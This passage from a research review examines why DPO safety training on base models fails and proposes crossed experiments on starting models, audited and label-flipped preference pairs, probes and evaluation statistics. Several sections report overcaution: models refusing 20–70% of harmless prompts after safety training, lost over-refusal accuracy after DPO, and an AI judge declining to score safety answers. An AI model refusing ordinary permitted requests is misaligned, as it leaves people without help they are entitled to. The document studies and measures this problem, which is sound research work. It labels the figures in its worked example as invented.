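A chosen refusal can be correct but unlike anything the model would write. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of chosen refusals for Index-1.9B-Chat, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. People wrote one set, and the SFT model wrote the other when a system prompt made it refuse.

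They report that the human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model. DPO on them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. The self-generated refusals taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects, so the team adopted them. The report gives no numbers for this comparison, and its evaluation of the finished chat model has no safety category, so we don't know how large the difference was.

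The example pair suggests that training on generic refusals could also cause over-refusal, even if their perplexity were low. The prompt asks how to create a computer virus. The human-written refusal is a statement that it can't answer for now and an invitation to ask another question, which would fit any request, including a harmless one. The self-generated refusal is specific to the topic, with an explanation of why viruses are harmful and suggestions for protecting a computer. Separating the effect of generic wording from that of perplexity would require comparing specific refusals written by people with specific refusals written by the model.

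This fault affected a model that had been through SFT, so it is not limited to base models. But it depends more directly on the starting model than a wrong label does, because a refusal that is likely under one model can be very unlikely under another. The repair also depends on SFT, because a base model may not follow a system prompt that tells it to refuse.

### Too few harmless requests

If every prompt in the dataset is harmful and every chosen answer is a refusal, the model can lower the loss by refusing everything. Such a dataset has no pairs that favour helping over refusing, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, with instructions as the chosen answer and a refusal as the rejected one. The likely symptom is a high refusal rate on both harmful and harmless requests.

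Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues saw this in some of their models. After training on nearly 4,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-70B refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts in two over-refusal tests. They also trained two models on much larger mixtures of harmful prompts. After training on 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the prompts in one test and 70% in the harder one, while the refusal rate of Qwen-2.5-72B stayed stable. They counted refusals by keyword, so an answer that opens with an apology can be wrongly counted as a refusal.

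They nevertheless advise against mixing ordinary preference data into safety training, because every mixture they tried left the models less safe than training on harmful prompts alone. This doesn't rule out adding harmless requests for balance. Their ordinary data came from a general preference dataset that mostly compares helpful answers, so a needless refusal would rarely appear as the worse answer. They also report only attack success rates for these mixtures, not over-refusal.

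Instruction-tuned models are clearly vulnerable to this fault, to varying degrees. A base model could be more vulnerable because it has a weaker tendency to answer ordinary requests. If all the assistant replies in its training data are refusals, it may learn that an assistant's turn normally contains a refusal, whatever the user asked.

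## Experiments that separate the explanations

When DPO fails on a base model, the lack of SFT, the model's representation of safety and the preference pairs may each be part of the cause. Most published experiments vary only one of these or change several together. To separate them, researchers need to vary the starting model and the preference pairs independently, and add tests aimed at particular explanations.

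### The crossed design

In a crossed design, researchers train every starting model on every set of pairs. Four starting models, all from the same base model, cover the main possibilities:

- the untouched base model
- the base model after SFT on harmless requests only ("format SFT"), which teaches it to answer and stop but not to refuse
- the base model after SFT that also includes refusals of harmful requests ("safety SFT")
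- the developer's own instruction-tuned version

Each of these trains on six sets of pairs:

- a public safety dataset in its original form
- an audited version, without wrong labels, pairs of two refusals or pairs of two harmful answers
- three copies of the audited version with 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels flipped, so that the chosen and rejected answers swap places
- pairs of answers that the starting model generates itself

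This gives 24 combinations. All six sets should contain the same number of pairs, because an audit shrinks the dataset, which means fewer updates.

General instruction datasets often contain refusals, which researchers have to remove before format SFT. They should then check the model's refusal rate before DPO. Safety SFT should use the same number of examples, with refusals in place of some harmless answers. The proportion replaced matters, because when Menezes and colleagues varied only the share of general instructions in their safety SFT, over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%.

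The starting model is also DPO's reference model, so changing one changes the other. With self-generated pairs, each starting model also trains on different answers. Researchers can control for the difference in answers by swapping the pairs, so that the base model trains on the format-SFT model's answers and vice versa.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers run four of the combinations and measure how often the trained models give coherent output. These figures are invented:

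| Starting model | Original pairs | Audited pairs | Gain from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| After format SFT | 85% | 92% | 7 points |
| Gain from format SFT | 65 points | 62 points | |

The starting model accounts for 62 to 65 points of the gain, and the data for 7 to 10. If the researchers had run only the base model on original pairs and the format-SFT model on audited pairs, they would have seen a gain of 72 points but could not have told how much came from the model and how much from the data.

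Whether the audit helps the base model more than the model after format SFT depends on the scale. Coherence rises by 10 percentage points for the base model and 7 after format SFT, but the odds of a coherent answer rise by a factor of 1.7 for the base model and 2.0 after format SFT. The model after format SFT is already coherent 85% of the time, so it has less room to improve in percentage points.

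The same runs could show the opposite pattern for safety, with format SFT having little effect and the audit having a large effect. Researchers therefore need a separate table for each outcome.

### Partial versions of the design

Xu and colleagues came closest to this design in their SafeRLHF experiments, but they added SFT on safe answers before filtering the pairs and never tested the filtered pairs without that extra SFT. The 24-point gain in safety from filtering may therefore depend on the earlier SFT. They had no untouched base model, and SFT on safe answers may teach format and safety together. When they switched to self-generated pairs, they also changed who labelled the pairs.

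They also ran PPO, the reinforcement-learning method used in InstructGPT, from the same Alpaca starting model. It reached a safety rate of 99.5%, compared with 55.4% for DPO, and the extra SFT raised PPO's rate only to 99.6%. The starting model could therefore learn to answer safely. But PPO trains on fresh samples from the model, so this comparison doesn't show whether DPO's loss or its fixed set of answers was the problem.

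Tunstall et al. and Ethayarajh et al. compared base and SFT starting models, but did not vary the quality of the preference pairs. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that DPO alone often failed to beat SFT alone, and that ORPO seemed to depend less on an SFT start. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compares SFT, DPO, and the two in sequence on paraphrase detection and text generation. None of these comparisons tests refusal.

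*From SFT to RL* (2026) tests different losses after different amounts of SFT, using models that detect security flaws in code. On one measure of how well the model tells flawed code from its patched version, DPO scored 34.9% higher after five epochs of SFT than after one, and ORPO scored 14.5% higher. ORPO did better than DPO after one epoch of SFT, but DPO did better after more, so testing only one starting model could have favoured either loss.

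### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can flip a known share of the labels to measure how much damage wrong labels do. If the base model becomes incoherent equally often at every flip rate, wrong labels are probably not the cause. If safety falls steadily as the rate rises, the model is learning from the labels, and researchers can use the results to judge the original dataset. For example, if the original pairs produce about the same safety as audited pairs with 20% of labels flipped, the faults in the original pairs do about as much harm as random errors in 20% of the labels.

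Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, flipped labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and trained Pythia-2.8B on the result. They call their starting models base models without safety alignment and report using the same base checkpoint for every method, so DPO appears to have started without SFT. Two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Nemotron Safety Guard, rated the answers to 798 held-out prompts:

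| Pythia-2.8B | Unsafe, MD-Judge | Unsafe, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 73.3% | 26.9% |
| DPO, original labels | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| DPO, 10% flipped | 60.8% | 17.4% |
| DPO, 20% flipped | 66.3% | 23.9% |
| DPO, 30% flipped | 69.1% | 25.2% |

With 30% of labels flipped, DPO improved safety only about a quarter as much as it did with no flips, as measured by either classifier. It never made the model less safe, which fits the earlier calculation that random label errors weaken a preference but reverse it only when more than half the labels are wrong. The difference between flipping no labels and flipping 10% is small enough to be chance, and its direction depends on the classifier.

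This experiment covers one starting model and has no audited pairs, so even the row with original labels contains some errors. If 10% of a dataset's labels are already wrong and researchers flip 20% of all labels at random, the true error rate is 26%, because some flips correct existing mistakes. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that a training method designed to resist noise did better than DPO even on unflipped data, which suggests that the data already contained noise. Flipping the audited pairs avoids most of this uncertainty.

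Other flip tests also show gradual damage. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, preference accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the flip rate rose from zero to 40%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO models trained on partly flipped labels with one trained on clean labels. The win rate against the clean-label model was 45.9% at 10% flips and 34.5% at 30%, where 50% is a tie. These figures measure preference quality and don't show whether any model became incoherent.

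*PLC-DPO* (2026) trains every method on the same corrupted dataset at each flip rate. The crossed design should likewise use the same corrupted datasets for every starting model. It also helps to nest the flips, so that the 20% set contains all the flips in the 10% set. A few unlucky choices then can't distort the trend.

Real labelling errors are rarely random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) studies label flips whose probability depends on the pair, including on features related to length. For safety data, researchers could add a version in which most flips affect short refusals. This could teach the model that longer answers are better, whereas random flips at the same rate would not.

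One more set, with 50% of labels flipped, would serve as a placebo. Its labels would carry almost no information, but the model would still go through the same number of DPO updates on the same text. Any collapse in this run would have to come from the training itself.

### Reading the preference from the same model

Researchers can test whether the base model has a usable distinction between safe and unsafe answers by training a linear probe and an explicit reward model on the pairs that DPO uses. Both can use the same Bradley-Terry loss, but the probe leaves the base model unchanged, while training the reward model updates the whole network and can form distinctions that pretraining did not supply. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides a template for comparing an explicit reward model with DPO's implicit reward on the same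 data. It measures accuracy as the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward, counting ties as half. Before DPO training, the base model's implicit reward scores exactly 50%, because every reward is zero.

The three accuracies together are more informative than any one of them:

- If the probe is accurate but the implicit reward is not, the base model already had the distinction and DPO failed to use it.
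- If the probe is poor but the explicit reward model is accurate, the pairs contain a learnable distinction that the base model did not have in a simple form.
- If all three are poor, either the pairs are faulty or the model can't learn the distinction, and repeating the test on audited pairs should show which.
- If all three are accurate but the model still complies with harmful requests, it has learned to rank answers without becoming likely to write the safe ones, much as in Manacá's on-policy run.

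An accurate probe may be detecting only length or vocabulary, so researchers need to compare it with a classifier that uses only word counts and answer length. They should also test the probe on pairs whose labels have been audited. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a probe that is right 90% of the time will score only 74%.

### A matched preference unrelated to safety

If DPO fails on safety pairs, it may fail on any pairs with similar statistics. Researchers can test this by training the same base model on pairs that express a different preference but match the safety pairs in length and starting probability.

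Pairs that favour refusing an arbitrary topic, such as cooking, would closely match safety pairs. The chosen answer declines a cooking question and the rejected one gives the recipe, while other pairs favour helping with everything else. If a safety pair has a 30-token refusal with a log-probability of −60 and a 200-token harmful answer at −300, the matching cooking pair should have roughly the same lengths and log-probabilities. Researchers could also match the pairs on CHES, which predicts how far the chosen answer's probability will fall.

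If the base model becomes incoherent on both the cooking questions and the harmful ones, safety has nothing to do with the collapse. If it learns to decline cooking questions but not harmful ones, the format, the loss and the low probability of refusals can't fully explain the failure. The other possible causes are the safety labels and the model's understanding of harm, and audited preference pairs help to distinguish between them.

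Cooking may be easier to detect than harm because a few words usually identify it, whereas a harmful request can look like a harmless one. The experiment would therefore benefit from including a topic that is about as hard for a probe to detect as harm.

### Adding a likelihood term

Adding the SFT loss on the chosen answer to DPO gives

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

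where $|y_w|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. If this makes a collapsing base model coherent, there are two possible reasons. The term may have stopped good answers from losing probability, or it may have taught the model to answer and stop, as SFT would.

DPOP can help distinguish the explanations, because it penalises only falls below the starting probability. If DPOP is enough to keep the output coherent, falling probabilities were probably the cause. If only the SFT term works, the model probably lacked the skills that SFT teaches.

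The experiment also needs a run with only the SFT term, because imitating refusals can make a model safer without any comparison between answers. Razin and colleagues tested DPO with an added SFT term on refusals, but only in instruction-tuned models.

The likelihood term can do harm when the preference pairs are faulty. In the *CompassDPO* experiments, SFT on the preferred answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe rate, as measured by MD-Judge, from 32.2% to 70.6%, while DPO on the same pairs lowered it to 20.6%. SFT probably raised the rate because many preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are themselves unsafe. Researchers who tested the likelihood term only on the original pairs could wrongly conclude that SFT makes base models less safe in general.

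### Base models from before and after chatbots

If recent base models respond well to DPO because they have read chatbot conversations, models trained on text from before ChatGPT should do worse. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* used three such models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, so that any safety behaviour would come from the preference data. But all three went through SFT on the preferred answers before DPO, so the results don't show how older base models respond to DPO alone.

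In *CompassDPO*, DPO on the same pairs with the same settings lowered the unsafe rate, as measured by MD-Judge, from 73.3% to 57.1% for Pythia-2.8B and from 66.8% to 11.3% for Llama-3.2-3B. The models are similar in size, but Llama is newer. The difference fits the idea that exposure to chatbot text helps, but the comparison is rough because Llama also trained on far more text and is more capable in general.

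Another result from the same experiments suggests that Pythia could have learned more. The noise-resistant method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, which gives less weight to high-loss pairs, lowered Pythia's unsafe rate to 17.0% with the same pairs, learning rate and $\beta$. So neither the pairs nor the older model made a low unsafe rate impossible. However, Pythia may have scored as safe by writing irrelevant text.

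A better test would compare two models pretrained in the same way, except that developers had removed chatbot conversations and other assistant-like text from one model's data. The 6.9-billion-parameter models described earlier, whose training data contained different amounts of text about AI, show that such an experiment is feasible.

### What each explanation predicts

The table splits the training explanation into two: a base model may lack the skills that SFT teaches, or the DPO loss may damage skills the model already has. An asterisk marks a result that at least one other explanation in the same row also predicts.

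| Test | Missing SFT skills | Damage from the DPO loss | No usable safety distinction | Faulty pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model before and after DPO | Rambles equally in both | Rambles more afterwards | No safer* | No safer* or less safe |
| Format SFT before DPO | Coherent* | Coherent* | Still unsafe* | Still unsafe* |
| Audited pairs | No change* | No change* | No change* | Safer |
| Flipped labels | Incoherent at every rate* | Incoherent at every rate* | Unsafe at every rate | Less safe as flips increase |
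| Self-generated pairs | Still rambles | Less damage | Still unsafe | Safer if the new labels are right |
| Probe and explicit reward model | Accurate* | Accurate* | Near chance | Accurate on audited pairs only |
| Matched non-safety preference | Incoherent* | Incoherent* | Learned* | Learned* |
| Likelihood term on chosen answers | Coherent* | Coherent* | Still unsafe on new requests | Imitates the faulty answers |
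| Older base model | Less coherent than a newer one | No clear prediction | Learns less about safety | As unsafe as a newer one |

The large gain from format SFT in the worked example doesn't show why the base model failed. SFT supplies missing skills, but it also makes assistant-like answers more probable, which should reduce squeezing. Testing the base model before DPO, and comparing DPOP with the SFT term, would help to show whether missing skills or squeezing caused the failure.

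The predictions for audited pairs also assume that the audit changes only the labels. If it also removes pairs of similar answers, it may reduce likelihood displacement, and researchers could not attribute an improvement to the corrected labels alone. They can separate the two effects by correcting the labels first and removing similar pairs in a separate run.

If several explanations are true at once, the results will fall between the entries in the table, and the effect sizes in the crossed design will matter more than whether each prediction holds.

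### What to measure

Researchers should take every measurement before training and at several points during it, because some shifts in the single-prompt experiments reversed within a few dozen steps.

Experiments should record the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers separately, because the margin between them doesn't show which one moved. They should also measure the likelihood of unrelated text, including ordinary web pages and harmless questions with good answers, to show how far the damage spreads. Some drop in the likelihood of web pages is normal after format SFT, so a drop after preference optimisation matters only if it is larger than the drop from SFT alone.

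Researchers should track the share of answers that end, the share of repeated three-word sequences, and the probability of the end-of-sequence token after a complete answer. The length limit can distort the share of answers that end. Menezes and colleagues found that up to 32% of answers in their comparison were cut off at 512 tokens, and had to regenerate all of them with a limit of 1,024. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same limit allows some models to write more than others.

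Safety should be measured on answers that the model generates freely, because training on fixed pairs may improve little except the ranking of prepared answers, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also warns. Researchers should sort the free answers into refusals, safe and relevant answers, harmful answers, off-topic text and broken text. A single "unsafe" rate puts four of these categories together. It also depends heavily on the classifier. In the *CompassDPO* experiments, one classifier rated 73% of Pythia's answers before DPO as unsafe, while another rated 27% of the same answers as unsafe.

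Measuring over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless requests. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO improved the safety of a model already trained with SFT, but accuracy on an over-refusal test fell from 91.84% to 80.67%. In the *CompassDPO* experiments, every preference-trained version of Llama-3.2-3B often refused difficult but harmless requests. The model's drop to 11.3% unsafe answers may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

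An automatic judge can also fail to score some answers. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score answers on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, and it declined to score any answer to two of the six safety questions. Their earlier reports had averaged the scores for the other four without mentioning this. Researchers should report how many answers each judge declined to score.

### Learning rates and templates

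If every starting model uses the same learning rate, the comparison may only show which model that rate suits. A rate that works after SFT could ruin a base model or hardly change it. The *CompassDPO* experiments used a rate of 0.0000005 throughout, so they can't show whether Pythia would have become safer with a higher one. Batch size matters too, since DPO on Llama-3.2-3B tended to do worse with larger batches.

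Researchers should therefore try the same number of learning rates for each combination and choose the best rate by judging the answers the model generates to a separate set of validation prompts. Choosing by loss or training accuracy would favour models that rank the pairs well but write badly. They should also publish the results for the other rates. If a base model fails at every rate, there is much stronger evidence that the starting model is the cause.

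It also helps to compare models that have moved equally far from their starting points, as measured by KL divergence. Otherwise a model could seem resistant to damage only because training barely changed it.

Every combination should use the same chat template in training and testing. Plain-text speaker labels are a sensible choice, because a base model may not know a template's special tokens. The instruction-tuned model's developer trained it with a different template, so testing it with both would show how much the common one lowers its performance.

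### How many prompts and runs

Small tests can make very different models look alike. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts, the 95% Wilson interval runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

If the model refuses no prompts, $\hat p=0$ and the upper limit simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$. This limit is 19% for 0 refusals in 16 prompts and 1.7% for 0 in 218. With 16 prompts, a model that refuses one harmful request in six could look the same as one that never refuses.

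For this reason, Menezes and colleagues enlarged their final tests from 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests to 218 harmful and 184 harmless ones. But they had used the smaller sets to compare mixtures of SFT data. Over-refusal seemed to rise from 5.9% to 11.8% when the share of general data went from 50% to 60%, a difference of only two answers out of 34.

Researchers should give every model the same prompts so that they can compare the responses prompt by prompt. McNemar's test compares two models using only the prompts on which they differ. Suppose one model refuses 20 harmful requests that the other answers, and the other refuses 8 that the first answers. If the models were equally likely to refuse, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Comparing prompts can also reveal differences between models with the same refusal rate. The final Manacá model and another Portuguese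 model each refused 17 of 184 harmless requests, but they refused none of the same ones.

Testing on more prompts gives a better estimate for one trained model, but researchers need to train each combination several times with different random seeds to see how much the result varies between runs. If the share of coherent answers has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the difference between two combinations has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points with three seeds per combination, 7 with five and 5 with ten. In the worked example, three seeds would be enough to detect the 65-point gain from format SFT, but even five would leave the 7-point gain from the audit in doubt.

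Five seeds for each of the 24 combinations would take 120 training runs, not counting runs to tune the learning rates. A group with less computing power could start with ten seeds for each of the four combinations in the worked example, which would take 40 runs.
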